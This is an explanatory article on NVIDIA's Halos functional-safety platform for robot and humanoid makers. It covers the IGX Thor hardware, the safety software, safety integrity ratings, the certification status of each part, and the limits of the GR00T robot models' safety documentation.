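# NVIDIA's safety platform for robot and humanoid makers

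## What NVIDIA supplies to robot makers and what machine safety requires

NVIDIA is an American company known mainly for the processors that train and run large AI models. It also sells computers, software and AI models to companies that build robots, including humanoids, which have arms, hands and usually two legs. It does not sell robots itself. Its Halos platform combines safety hardware, software, tools and an inspection service for makers of autonomous machines. The company introduced Halos for self-driving vehicles in 2025 and launched a version for robots in June 2026. A ready-made safety system is clearly appealing for a young robot company with few safety engineers. It is harder to say how much Halos can improve the safety of a finished robot, because NVIDIA supplies only some of the parts.

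### A computer, a robot model and a simulator

A robot maker can take three things from NVIDIA, separately or together. One is a computer, which comes in two versions. Jetson Thor is a general module that runs AI models on board the robot, so the robot doesn't have to send camera images to a data center and wait for an answer. The developer kit went on sale on August 25, 2025, at $3,499, and NVIDIA (2025) listed Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and Figure among the early adopters. IGX Thor is an industrial computer with the same Thor chip. According to an NVIDIA developer post, it adds tolerance of vibration and temperature swings, up to ten years of support, and hardware and software that monitor for faults. The Jetson and IGX modules have the same pins and shape, so a company can develop a robot on Jetson Thor and later fit IGX Thor to the same carrier board, the circuit board that holds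 the module. Halos for Robotics runs on IGX Thor.

GR00T is a family of open AI models that turn camera images and instructions into humanoid movements. NVIDIA presented the newest, GR00T 2, on November 9, 2026. Earlier models of this type mainly predicted the robot's next movements, but GR00T 2 also predicts what the cameras will show afterwards, according to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, an article by 易 (2026) for the Chinese business site Huxiu. When a robot pushes a part into a slot, for instance, the model predicts both the arm's path and what happens once the part touches the slot. This lets NVIDIA train it on ordinary video of people at work, which contains no motor commands. The training set held about 403,000 hours of such video, compared with 23,500 hours of robots under human remote control. NVIDIA planned to release the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, in December 2026.

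The simulator, Isaac Sim, computes how a virtual robot and its surroundings would move and what the robot's cameras would record. A companion framework, Isaac Lab, trains robot models in virtual scenes. Developers first used simulation mostly to teach robots to walk. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) described a shift toward more precise tasks, such as aligning gears and connecting cables.

In June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) also announced a reference humanoid for academic research, a design that others can copy. It combines a Unitree H2 Plus body, five-fingered Sharpa hands, a Jetson Thor computer and GR00T software. A larger expansion of the Isaac tools followed in October. In *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design*, Rojas (2026) interprets that expansion as an effort to bring more industrial robot makers into a single software stack. A robot built with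 Jetson Thor, GR00T and Isaac could still have nothing dedicated to stopping it when someone steps in front of it.

### Stopping a robot when a person approaches

That job falls under functional safety, the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control and protection systems working correctly, including when a component fails. Functional safety covers an automatic stop, which relies on working electronics, but not padding on a robot's arm, which protects people even if the electronics fail.

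In *英伟达发布Halos软件，加速人形机器人商业化安全认证*, written for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 杨 says the usual practice with industrial robots has long been to put the robot in a cage, or to fit it with obstacle sensors and stop it when a person comes near. On a wheeled robot that moves boxes around a warehouse, for example, a laser scanner measures the distance to whatever is ahead. A small program compares that distance with a limit and sends a stop command if the distance is too short. Circuits in the motor drives then cut the power, and the brakes close. The whole chain, from scanner to brake, carries out one safety function, which is a specific protective action.

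A separate control system plans the route and picks up the boxes. Engineers try to isolate it from the safety function so that a bug in route planning cannot disable the stop. The diagrams in NVIDIA's February 2026 safety brief for IGX Thor show the safety function and the ordinary control system as separate blocks.

The distance at which the scanner must detect a person depends on how far the person and the robot travel before the robot stops. Suppose a person walks toward the robot at 1.6 meters per second while the robot rolls toward the person at 1 meter per second. Sensing and deciding take 0.3 seconds, and braking takes another 0.5. In those 0.8 seconds, the person covers 1.28 meters. The robot covers 0.30 meters before the brakes act and another 0.25 as it slows evenly to a halt. The scanner therefore has to detect the person at 1.83 meters or more, before any allowance for measurement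 error. If the computer takes half a second longer, the distance rises by 1.3 meters. Because even a correct decision is useless if it comes too late, safety engineers care far more about a computer's worst response time than its average.

A scanner can stop working, a cable can come loose, or a program can hang. To guard against such faults, designers have each part send a regular signal, called a "heartbeat". If the signal stops, the robot goes to its safe state, the condition it must reach when something goes wrong. For the warehouse robot, this means standing still with the motors off. Engineers call a machine that becomes safe when it loses power fail-passive. A humanoid on two legs may instead fall over when it loses power, possibly onto the person the stop should protect.

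How reliable the chain has to be depends on how badly the machine could hurt someone and how often people come near it. Standards bodies have written several scales for this, and NVIDIA's documents use the four below. The last grade on each scale is the strictest.

| Rating | Standard | Grades | What it rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety integrity level (SIL) | IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems in general | 1 to 4 | How reliable a safety function must be |
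| Performance level (PL) | ISO 13849, for machinery | a to e | The reliability of a machine's safety function |
| Automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) | ISO 26262, for road vehicles | A to D | The road-vehicle counterpart of SIL |
| Systematic capability (SC) | IEC 61508 | 1 to 4 | How well a development process guards against design mistakes |

For a safety function in constant or frequent use, SIL 2 means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, and SIL 3 means fewer than one per ten million. Performance levels d and e cover the same two ranges. A failure is "dangerous" if it leaves the protection unavailable, even if nobody is nearby. A thousand robots running day and night accumulate about 8.8 million hours a year, so they could have nearly nine dangerous failures a year at the SIL 2 limit and fewer than one at the SIL 3 limit.

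ASIL is harder to convert because car engineers set the level partly by judging whether the driver could still avoid the accident, and a warehouse robot has no driver.

Systematic capability (SC) concerns design mistakes rather than random hardware failures. Engineers can estimate how often hardware fails at random, but a design mistake is present in every copy from the start, so it has no failure rate. Developers guard against such mistakes through disciplined specification, review and testing. One product can therefore have different ratings for the two kinds of fault. In its June 2026 safety brief, NVIDIA described the process behind the IGX chip as compatible with IEC 61508 up to SC 3, but the chip's handling of random failures as compatible only up to SIL 2. The exception was the Functional Safety Island, a separate set of processors inside the chip that monitors the rest, at SIL 3.

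### Why a safe part does not make a safe robot

A rating of this sort does not make a component safe by itself. Whether a computing fault injures anyone depends on the weight and speed of the arm, the quality of the brakes and who is nearby, and the chip's supplier knows none of these. The supplier therefore assumes certain conditions of use, has an assessor examine the part under those conditions, and lists them in a safety manual. They might include a temperature range, a self-test at every start, or a second device that monitors the chip's heartbeat signal. The robot maker then has to show that the whole machine meets these conditions and that the complete chain reaches the level the hazard requires, since a stop function that relies on an unrated camera does not reach SIL 3 even if its processor does.

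In IGX Thor systems, a safety microcontroller does some of the monitoring. This small independent processor watches the Thor chip for faults and triggers a response. According to the June brief, it is on the carrier board, not the module. A robot maker that buys only the module and designs its own board must therefore provide the microcontroller, wire it correctly and show that it works. NVIDIA's documentation includes a safety manual and an application note on using IGX Thor in safety systems. But in its technical post on the Halos launch, NVIDIA offered the application note only under a nondisclosure agreement, which makes it difficult for an outsider to judge whether a given robot follows it.

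NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* page refers readers to current assessment and certification documents for the applicable configuration and scope. A product that has passed review at NVIDIA's laboratory still needs an outside body, such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions, to certify the final system. An announcement that something is "certified" is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which part, version and conditions the certification covers.

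### Parts that fail and models that choose badly

A robot can also hurt someone while every part of it works as specified. For example, a humanoid might be carrying a crate that hides a crouching coworker from its cameras. Its model could then output a step forward even though the memory and processor have made no errors. IGX Thor's error-correcting memory can repair a flipped bit, but it can't fix a model that has learned the wrong thing.

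A part that fails and a learned model that picks a harmful action on a working computer need different remedies. Engineers can detect a failed part by duplicating it and comparing the outputs, or by running self-tests. Comparing two copies of the same model doesn't reveal its mistakes, because both copies will make the same mistake when given the same image.

NVIDIA's Halos includes a reference design in which fixed cameras in a warehouse detect people near a robot. If the lights dim, the images may no longer resemble the model's training data. Engineers call such images out-of-distribution input, and the model's accuracy on them is unknown. The cameras and the computer still work, but NVIDIA says the model's reliability "can no longer be assured". A separate monitor flags the change, and the robot's onboard safety functions take effect again.

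A monitor of that type helps with strange-looking inputs, but a model can also err on ordinary ones. 易 reported that on 50 tasks the robot had never performed, GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstrations and 95% of the time after five demonstrations of each task. These rates measure task success rather than safety, since a failure may be only a dropped part. Still, one failure in twenty attempts is far from one dangerous failure in a million hours, which is why engineers look for protection outside the model that moves the robot.

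Verification is the other difficulty. When NVIDIA launched Halos for cars, its lead researcher on autonomous vehicles, Marco Pavone, said that AI systems developed end to end "preclude traditional compositional design and verification". Classical functional safety depends heavily on checking a system piece by piece, which engineers cannot do with an end-to-end system because it has no separate pieces with separate specifications. Standards bodies have begun to address this problem with a technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469, and a planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

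The old rule of stopping near people avoids much of this trouble because the robot halts before the model's mistakes can hurt anyone. Humanoid makers want to relax it. Amit Goel, who manages robotics products at NVIDIA, told reporters that the rule falls far short for humanoids. Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, argued that a humanoid must judge from its surroundings what it may touch, move or push, and that making it too weak to hurt anyone would also make it useless, according to 杨. This argument is sound but incomplete. If a robot may hand a tool to a coworker, the presence of a person no longer determines whether it should stop. More of the decision then depends on a learned model, and the established methods are weakest for such models.

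### From cars to robots, 2025 to 2026

NVIDIA began with vehicles, announcing an inspection laboratory for car makers and their suppliers at the CES trade show in January 2025 and launching Halos that March. In June 2025, at its GTC conference in Paris, it extended both to robotics. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American body that checks the competence of inspection organizations, widened the laboratory's accreditation to cover functional safety for robots. Huang's *European Robot Makers Adopt NVIDIA Isaac, Omniverse and Halos* lists Boston Dynamics and the forklift manufacturer KION among the first robotics members. Jetson Thor went on sale in August. In October NVIDIA announced IGX Thor in Washington and expected to release it in December.

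NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics on June 22, 2026, at the Automate trade show in Chicago. NVIDIA (2026) called it the industry's first full-stack safety system for robots and named Agility, which makes the humanoid Digit, as the first company to use it. The February 2026 brief had already covered the same chip features and fault-monitoring software, the Safety Extension Package. By the June edition, NVIDIA had made that software part of Halos Core, the base system software of Halos. At launch, Halos Core was in early access, and TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting the computer, the software and the sensor link for certification readiness. Reports of a certificate under IEC 61508 came in December 2026.

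NVIDIA bases much of its argument on its automotive work, which it put at more than 18,600 engineering years. That figure measures only the effort spent on cars. The methods for developing chips and system software probably carry over well, since the standards for cars and machines require similar discipline. Knowledge of what makes a movement dangerous carries over less easily, because a self-driving car mostly has to avoid contact, while a humanoid has to touch things to do its work.

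### Three layers, and who sets the practice

Halos for Robotics has three layers. The first is hardware, consisting of IGX Thor and the Holoscan Sensor Bridge, which connects sensors and motors to the computer over Ethernet. The second is Halos OS, which runs on that hardware and combines Halos Core with safety applications such as the warehouse-camera design. The third is a service in which staff at the Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab review how a product integrates the hardware and software, and issue an inspection certificate. The final sign-off comes from an outside body, according to the electronics trade site All About Circuits, although the same article described this layer as "certification itself".

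GR00T is not in any of the three layers NVIDIA listed at the launch. NVIDIA also said in its technical post that its robotics middleware, the software that links a robot's programs to one another, was "not yet for safety applications". Most of the system therefore addresses component failures. The warehouse-camera design addresses one kind of model error, in detecting people, but robot makers are left to handle errors in the model that moves the robot.

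NVIDIA wants robots to have "a single common safety architecture" and presents Halos as the replacement for individual firms' ad hoc arrangements. It also reports holding convenor roles in the international work on IEC 61508 and ISO/IEC TS 22440, so it helps shape safety standards as well as selling products. In *Halos signals Nvidia's bid to make safety certification the robotics gateway*, Liang (2026) interprets this as an attempt by NVIDIA, which makes no robots, to control entry to the market.

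A common platform is reasonable because only NVIDIA knows its chip well enough to analyze how it fails, and dozens of small companies would waste effort repeating that work, if they could do it at all. Assessors who have studied the platform once can also spend more of their time on the robot. But an undetected flaw in Halos Core would be present in every robot that runs it, and a robot maker that relies on NVIDIA's certificate alone may never do its own analysis of the robot, which NVIDIA cannot do for it. NVIDIA cannot measure how far Digit travels before it stops, for example, or decide which of its movements would injure someone. Halos will change safety practice if it leads more robot makers to do this analysis and submit the results to an outside assessor, but not if they only buy the computer.

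## The chip and system software: what design documents and certificates show

Any analysis of a finished robot has to begin with what its computer does when part of the computer breaks. NVIDIA describes this for IGX Thor in its safety brief and its technical post on the Halos launch.

### From a fault to a stop

If the supply voltage to the main processors drops while a warehouse robot is lifting a box, the processors may keep running but make arithmetic errors, and the robot's arm could then receive an unpredictable command. A voltage monitor on the chip detects the drop. Other monitors measure the temperature and check the clocks, and error-correcting memory checks data as the processors read it. NVIDIA counts more than 22,000 of these safety mechanisms across the chip.

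The Safety Extension Package collects the resulting error signals. NVIDIA's February brief lists an "error collator" for this and a function that forwards the signals to the Functional Safety Island inside the chip and the safety microcontroller on the carrier board. Firmware on these processors then triggers a response. NVIDIA supplies reference firmware for both, but the robot maker has to choose the response to each error. A single corrected memory error might only need to be logged, whereas a voltage drop would call for an immediate stop. To stop the warehouse robot, the microcontroller would switch off the signal that allows the motor drives to run, and the brakes would close.

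The forwarding can fail too, so NVIDIA uses heartbeat signals at several layers. If the island hangs, its heartbeat stops, and the microcontroller can halt the robot without receiving an error message. If the robot maker also wires the drives to run only while they receive a constant signal from the microcontroller, the robot also stops if the microcontroller stops working.

A broken monitor is hard to detect because a working one also gives no signal until something goes wrong. Engineers call this a latent fault. The chip's In-System Test looks for latent faults by running self-tests on the logic and memory. How much the test helps depends on how often it runs, but NVIDIA gives no interval in the brief. NVIDIA also omits the time between a fault and the signal that reports it, which a robot maker needs to calculate a safe distance.

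### Why the island has its own power and clocks

If the safety island shared a power supply with the main processors, the same voltage drop could disable both the processors and the circuits that should catch their errors. A shared clock would be just as bad. Safety software often uses a watchdog, a timer that raises an alarm when a program takes too long to respond. If the shared clock runs slow, the watchdog also slows down and does not flag a late response.

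A common-cause failure is a single event that disables two supposedly independent parts, and it limits how much duplication can improve safety. Suppose two processors each fail dangerously once per million hours, and either can stop the robot. If 20% of those failures hit both at once, the pair fails at least 0.2 times per million hours, which is no better than SIL 2. If separate power and clocks cut the shared portion to 5%, that minimum falls to 0.05 per million hours, which is in the SIL 3 range.

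NVIDIA describes the island as "maximally independent" of the rest of the chip. The qualifier is appropriate because both are on the same piece of silicon, so severe overheating or a cracked package could destroy them together. The microcontroller is a separate component and should survive. Infineon, NXP and Texas Instruments make suitable microcontrollers. NVIDIA's comparison of the IGX Thor products lists one in the board kit and in both developer kits.

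### Halos Core with Linux, or with Linux and QNX

Halos Core comes in two configurations. In the simpler one, Linux runs on the main processors, while small real-time operating systems, which are designed to finish tasks by a deadline, run on the island and the microcontroller. NVIDIA's February diagrams show the ordinary control system running under Linux and the safety function running on the island, so the robot maker doesn't have to show that Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code, is reliable enough to protect people.

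But the safety function then has to fit on the island. NVIDIA rates the island at up to 12,000 DMIPS, a score on an old benchmark of simple instructions. That is plenty for comparing a distance with a limit, or for the logic that determines when a forklift may ignore its own sensors, but far too little for a large neural network that detects people in several camera images at once.

The other configuration adds a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into virtual machines with separate memory and operating systems. Linux runs the AI models in one virtual machine, and QNX, a commercial real-time operating system with a long record in safety equipment, runs the safety functions in the other. A crash under Linux should leave QNX running, and the safety functions can use the main processors, which are much faster than the island. According to QNX's *Simplifying Safety in Robotics*, only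 the most essential functions run in its kernel, while drivers, file systems and networking run as isolated programs, so the failure of one does not spread to safety-critical programs.

That isolation helps against software faults, but both virtual machines depend on the same processor hardware. QNX advertises QNX OS for Safety 8.0 "along with NVIDIA IGX Thor" as pre-certified up to SIL 3 and ASIL D, but NVIDIA rates the parts of the chip outside the island at only SIL 2 for random hardware failures. A safety function that runs solely on the main processors therefore does not qualify for SIL 3 just because its operating system is pre-certified to that level.

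A designer who needs a higher level can run the check on two different processors and stop the robot if the results disagree. NVIDIA suggests several pairs, including the main processor with the island's processor, and the graphics processor with a separate vision accelerator. The processors in each pair differ in design, so they are less likely to share a defect. For ISO 13849, NVIDIA draws a similar two-channel arrangement. Each channel has its own input, logic and output, and the two logic units check each other.

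The June edition of NVIDIA's brief also includes a diagram of a safety function that uses AI in a single channel, together with a safety monitor and a "safety decision engine". This design is closer to what humanoid makers want, because it lets a learned model contribute to protection. It is also harder to justify, because there is no second result to compare and safety depends almost entirely on how well the monitor recognizes a bad output from the model.

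Both configurations also have to prevent a busy AI model from slowing the safety function, a requirement safety engineers call freedom from interference. Memory controls stop a program from writing into another program's memory, firewalls block unwanted traffic inside the chip, and a watchdog monitors jobs on the graphics processor. Developers can also divide the graphics processor into isolated portions, so that a sudden load on one doesn't take computing time from another. These features help only if the robot maker configures them properly. If the person detector's portion is too small, for instance, every stop will be late.

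### Extending protection to the sensors

A fault-free computer can still act on a damaged or outdated image. The Holoscan Sensor Bridge connects the sensors to IGX Thor over Ethernet and writes their data directly into the computer's memory, which reduces delay. NVIDIA says the bridge can support hundreds of sensors.

The bridge sends safety data over a protocol that NVIDIA rates at SIL 2 from end to end. Such protocols generally add a counter, a checksum and an identifier to each message so that the receiver can detect when one is missing, repeated, corrupted or from the wrong device. The receiver also treats a message that arrives too late as a fault. The cables and switches in between need no safety rating, because the two ends detect any error they introduce. The bridge also authenticates devices and encrypts the data to keep out attackers, and it supports watermarks and camera tests,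 which presumably help detect a frozen picture.

Halos Core includes a second piece of communication software, the Edge Safety Link, which connects IGX to safety-related sensors and actuators. Developers can build established factory protocols such as PROFIsafe and CIP Safety on top of it. This helps robot makers that want to keep a certified laser scanner or motor drive they already have.

The protocol can deliver a message intact even if the image in it is useless, for example because dust covers the lens. The robot maker also has to add up the failure rates of the whole chain. Suppose the sensor fails dangerously 0.3 times per million hours, the link 0.2 times, the computer 0.4 times and the brakes 0.2 times. Each part is within the SIL 2 range, but together they fail dangerously 1.1 times per million hours, which is above the SIL 2 limit of one.

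### One chip, several ratings

In both editions of the brief, NVIDIA separately rates how it developed the product and how the hardware handles random failures. The table below also includes the sensor protocol, which NVIDIA rates in its technical post.

| What NVIDIA rates | Under ISO 26262, for road vehicles | Under IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|
| Development process for the chip | Compliant up to ASIL D | Compatible up to SIL 3/SC 3 |
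| Development process for the safety software | Compliant up to ASIL D | Compatible up to SIL 3/SC 3 |
| Random hardware failures, Thor chip | Meets ASIL B | Compatible up to SIL 2 |
| Random hardware failures, safety island | No separate rating | Compatible up to SIL 3 |
| Holoscan Sensor Bridge protocol | No rating | SIL 2 |

ISO 26262's target for ASIL D is to cover 99% of the single faults that could defeat a safety goal, compared with 90% for ASIL B. For the same number of faults, a chip that just meets the ASIL B target could leave ten times as many uncovered as one that just meets the ASIL D target.

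NVIDIA calls its development process "compliant" with the car standard but only "compatible" with IEC 61508, the standard more relevant to robots. It doesn't define the difference in the brief. The wording most naturally means that NVIDIA developed the product under the car standard and believes the results will also satisfy an IEC 61508 assessor.

NVIDIA's publicity and the trade press tend to blur these distinctions. In its developer post on IGX Thor, NVIDIA wrote that the product "complies with" both standards and, in the same sentence, that it "targets" ASIL D/SC 3 and SIL 2. On a marketing page, it described the safety island as "designed to meet" the standards and later as "certified to" them. NVIDIA called the island "SIL 3 capable" in its June post, but *Nvidia First to Roll Out Full-Stack Safety System for Physical AI* (James, 2026) reported that it was "certified" to that level.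 A buyer who saw only "ASIL D" and "SIL 3" could easily conclude that the entire computer had the higher rating for every type of fault.

### Forty failures a year, or four

If 10,000 robots each run 4,000 hours a year, the fleet runs 40 million hours a year. It would have 40 dangerous hardware failures a year at the upper limit of SIL 2, which is one per million hours, and four at the upper limit of SIL 3, which is one per ten million hours.

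These figures are upper limits for one complete safety function per robot, from sensor to brake. They are not forecasts for IGX Thor, and a good design could do much better. To estimate the computer's share, a robot maker needs NVIDIA's failure analysis (an FMEDA), which lists how each part can fail, how often it does, and how many of those failures the monitors detect. NVIDIA lists this analysis among its safety documents, but the brief gives no failure rates.

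Neither figure covers a model's wrong decisions. Suppose the model that moves each robot chooses one movement per second, and only one choice in a billion is dangerous. Over 40 million hours the fleet would make 144 billion choices, of which 144 would be dangerous, even if no component failed. The one-in-a-billion rate is invented, and nobody has shown that a humanoid model is that reliable. Moving from SIL 2 to SIL 3 would prevent 36 hardware failures a year but none of the 144 dangerous choices. Better hardware would still help, because a separate safety function can stop some of those movements only if it is working at the time.

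### What TÜV Rheinland certified

NVIDIA has used two German assessment companies that have similar names but are independent of each other. TÜV SÜD did much of the work on cars, and TÜV Rheinland has assessed the robot platform.

In both editions of the brief, NVIDIA listed a TÜV Rheinland inspection report among its safety documents, but no certificate. An inspection report records what the assessors examined and found, which may include problems the company still has to fix. In a certificate, the assessor formally declares that a product meets named requirements within a stated scope.

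On December 3, after NVIDIA's conference in Washington, 권서아, a reporter for the Korean news site iNews24, wrote that IGX Thor had obtained safety certification from TÜV Rheinland. Certification is a significant step beyond an inspection report, but 권 gave neither the standard nor the level. 권 also called IGX Thor a chip, while NVIDIA uses the name for a family of four products built around one. The opening summary of NVIDIA's own announcement from the conference (NVIDIA, 2026) covers partners building safer robots but does not mention a certificate.

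The certificate's value to a robot maker depends on the missing details. If it covers only the chip, the maker still needs evidence for the operating system and the board. If it covers a particular NVIDIA board with a particular version of Halos Core, a company that designs its own carrier board has to show that its changes don't affect safety. A SIL 2 certificate would not support a safety function that needs SIL 3 unless the designer adds a second channel. The news is good evidence that an outside body has accepted some part of IGX Thor, but a buyer who hasn't seen the certificate would be unwise to assume that it covers the software.

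The software's certification status is even less clear. Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026) reports that TÜV SÜD had certified Halos Core under ISO 26262. Controls, Drives & Automation's *physical AI Full stack safety*, which has a nearly identical list of partners, reports that TÜV SÜD had only inspected it. NVIDIA called Halos Core "certified to automotive safety standards" in June. On its *Robotics Safety* page, NVIDIA calls Halos OS "safety-certified" and describes the hardware as "certifiable" in one place and "certified" in another.

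The same page still offered Halos Core for IGX as early-access software in November 2026. A company can start designing with early-access software, but the software is likely to change, and a certificate normally applies to a specific version. A robot maker that bases its safety argument on the early-access version may have to repeat some of the work for the final release. Halos OS was also due to include a package of certification evidence for FreeRTOS, a small real-time operating system, but Amazon Web Services, which maintains FreeRTOS, had not yet supplied it at the launch.

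NVIDIA keeps the application note confidential and opens its detailed architecture documents only to registered developers. An assessor can sign a nondisclosure agreement, but a warehouse operator or a workers' representative has to rely on what the robot maker chooses to disclose.

### What carries over from cars

NVIDIA argues that robot makers inherit years of work on vehicle safety. The argument is strongest for the chip and its development. NVIDIA uses the same hardware and software development processes, and the same tools, for both cars and robots. Sharing tools saves effort because NVIDIA has already gathered evidence for cars that its compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, is trustworthy. Assessors want this evidence because a faulty compiler can insert an error into correct code.

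ISO 26262 is derived from IEC 61508, so both require engineers to trace each safety requirement through design and testing and to analyze how the hardware can fail. ISO 13849 is aimed at machine builders. An engineer who has documented a memory controller for a car assessor will have most of the documentation a robot assessor asks for.

NVIDIA supports its case with large totals, including 21 billion "safety transistors", 7 million lines of safety-assessed code and more than 30 certificates and reports. These totals show that the company has experience with outside assessment, but NVIDIA doesn't break them down by product, so it's unclear how much of the assessed code runs on a robot. Some of the vehicle assessments also concern things robots don't use. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *NVIDIA DRIVE Hyperion Platform Achieves Critical Automotive Safety and Cybersecurity Milestones* reports that,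 as of 2025, TÜV Rheinland had assessed NVIDIA's driving software against United Nations vehicle rules. At that point, DriveOS 6.0, a car operating system from the line that led to Halos Core, conformed to ASIL D "pending certification release".

Cars and robots differ more in their conditions of use than in their development methods. A car driven for an hour a day runs for about 5,500 hours in 15 years. A robot working 4,000 hours a year passes that figure in its second year and reaches 40,000 hours in ten years, so its components have far more time to wear out. Latent faults may also stay hidden for longer, because a car can test itself whenever the driver starts or parks it, while a robot that works several shifts without a restart has fewer pauses for testing. An engineer who reuses the car analysis for a robot has to check the assumed lifetime and the test interval.

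The hardware around the chip also varies more in robots than in vehicles. For vehicles, NVIDIA offers DRIVE Hyperion, a reference platform that specifies sensors as well as the computer. Robot makers choose their own sensors and motors, and often their own carrier board, so each new combination needs an analysis of how a fault in one part affects the others. A delay in reporting a fault could be acceptable in a warehouse vehicle that has a meter to spare but dangerous in an arm that has to stop within a few centimeters.

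A humanoid may need a different response to a fault than a self-driving car does. The car can often slow down and pull over, but a humanoid that shuts down may fall. Its maker must therefore show that part of the control system can keep running after a fault so that the robot can lower itself to the ground.

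## Instructions and model documents for developers using GR00T and Jetson Thor

NVIDIA's fault monitoring and safety manuals are for companies that buy IGX Thor. A small company can build a humanoid without them by downloading a GR00T model and buying a Jetson Thor module, and it doesn't have to join a Halos program. Its safety guidance then comes mainly from the model card, a short document in which a model's developer describes its uses, tests and limits. The license, the hardware manuals and NVIDIA's developer forum supply the rest.

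The weights of GR00T 2 were not due until December 2026, so a company already building a robot had to use GR00T N1.7, which NVIDIA released in early access in April.

### How GR00T produces a movement

GR00T N1.7 takes in camera images, a written instruction, the robot's joint readings and a number that identifies the type of robot. A vision-language model interprets the images and the instruction. A second network then produces a "chunk", a short sequence of upcoming motor commands, according to a copy of NVIDIA's model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

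The second network uses flow matching. It starts with random numbers in place of the commands and shifts them, in a few steps, toward commands that fit the scene. Suppose the correct elbow angle is 0.2 radians and the random starting value is 1.0. The network predicts a change of −0.8. NVIDIA used four steps in its speed tests. With four steps, the software applies a quarter of the predicted change each time, so the value goes from 1.0 to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. In practice, the network makes a new prediction for all the joints at every step.

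GR00T outputs a table of numbers for the robot's motor controls. NVIDIA's model card gives the format of these numbers but no maximum speed or force. It also lists no forbidden movements and mentions no filter between the model and the motors. A model trained on gentle demonstrations will usually produce gentle movements, but flow matching does not rule out abrupt ones.

A robot maker can add a speed limit outside the model. If GR00T commands the elbow to turn 0.8 radians in a twentieth of a second, the joint would have to reach 16 radians per second, and a hand 40 centimeters from the elbow would move at 6.4 meters per second. Capping the joint at 2 radians per second would limit the hand to 0.8 meters per second. The maker would also need a force limit, because a slow arm can still crush a finger against a shelf. Both limits should run in the motor drives or on a separate controller, so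 that they still work if the computer running GR00T crashes.

The model's response time also affects a robot's stopping distance. With one camera, N1.7 takes about 145 milliseconds per chunk on a Jetson AGX Thor computer with standard software, and 94 with NVIDIA's optimized version. A robot rolling at 1 meter per second covers about 14 centimeters in the first case and 9 in the second. NVIDIA gives a single figure for each setup, so a maker still has to measure the worst case before calculating a stopping distance.

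GR00T 2's predictions of future camera images could in principle help a robot foresee a collision. NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* presents such predictions as a way for robots to plan and adapt to new tasks. A maker using them to protect people would need to know how often they are wrong when a person is in view. Docca's GR00T 2 announcement does not include that error rate.

### Tests of success and a warning about safety

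NVIDIA tested whether N1.7 completes tasks. The model card lists 57 simulated tasks, for which software measured the success rate. On real robots, human observers in a laboratory judged how well the model packed groceries, handled unfamiliar objects and passed items from one robot to another. None of the listed tests counts collisions, measures contact forces or puts a person in the robot's path, so a robot could score a success while moving in a way that would hit a coworker standing nearby.

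The card doesn't give scores for these tests. For details, NVIDIA refers readers to the technical report *GR00T N1* (2025), which came out more than a year before N1.7, so a developer cannot treat its results as results for the newer model. The copy of the card also has "Follow Instructions" where a figure for computing load belongs, and it lists the same training data for two versions of the model named after different datasets. An assessor would want these errors corrected, because a model's training data is part of the evidence for where it can be expected to work.

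The published results for GR00T 2 are stronger, but they also measure task success rather than safety. Docca reports that it completed 40 of 50 tasks at least once without a demonstration, and that its average success rate was 71% after one demonstration of each task. 易 reports that in another test the robot assembled three kinds of toys, succeeding 97 or 98 times out of 100 with each. A separate reasoning model plans and checks the work, while GR00T 2 carries out the movements and recovers from errors. Recovery is useful in a factory, but a robot that notices a dropped part and picks it up may still not notice a person's hand next to it. Docca's account of GR00T 2 includes no safety test.

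NVIDIA addressed safety more directly in the documents for an earlier version, GR00T N1.6. The *Safety & Security* card describes the model as "not tested or intended" for mission-critical applications that require functional safety. Anyone who uses it in one does so at their own risk and has to add the necessary guardrails. The *Explainability* card contains the same warning and lists developers who build and fine-tune robot models as the intended users.

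The most sensible reading of the warning is that a maker may let GR00T choose a robot's movements, including near people, but must not rely on it to protect anyone. The main card for N1.7 omits this warning. In that card, NVIDIA makes users responsible for safe integration, including guardrails, and refers them to separate cards for more information. A hurried developer could easily miss the warning.

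### A license to deploy

N1.6 had a different license, and NVIDIA made commercial use a selling point of N1.7. In its *EARLY ACCESS* forum announcement, the company wrote that the release "removes the licensing barrier for moving to deployment". The NVIDIA Open Model License allows companies to use the model commercially and create and distribute modified versions.

In an April post, NVIDIA (2026) called N1.7 "factory-floor ready" for material handling, packaging and inspection, then explained the phrase in terms of the commercial license. A small company might read it as a statement about safety, but the model was still in early access and NVIDIA's listed tests measured only task success.

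Under the license published with NVIDIA's *Cosmos Reason2 2B*, the vision-language model inside N1.7, users lose their rights if they disable a safety guardrail in the model without adding a similar one. This clause protects existing guardrails, but the N1.7 card describes no limit on movement, so a robot maker has little to preserve.

As of November, NVIDIA had not yet attached a license to the planned release of GR00T 2, according to Maldonado (2026), in *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre*. NVIDIA had published a newer general license, the Open Model Agreement (NVIDIA, 2026), in April, but the GR00T N1.7 model card names the older one. On December 1, NVIDIA again described GR00T 2 as "open", but that description alone does not establish whether a company may sell robots that run the model.

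### Jetson Thor has the chip but not the safety support

Jetson Thor and IGX Thor use the same chip, so a developer might reasonably expect them to have the same safety features. NVIDIA's marketing encourages this expectation. Its May 2026 page *What Are the Best Platforms for Robotics Companies* says of Jetson and IGX together that "these platforms provide functional safety capabilities".

In the NVIDIA forum thread *Request for TA1090SA-A1 NDA and datasheet & Functional Safety documents*, an engineer analyzing a customer's design asked for the failure rates and failure modes of a Thor chip. The reply was that Jetson Thor does not support functional safety and that the engineer should use IGX Thor. When the engineer explained that the chip was for a vehicle, the engineer was referred to a different forum. The thread closed without the documents the engineer needed.

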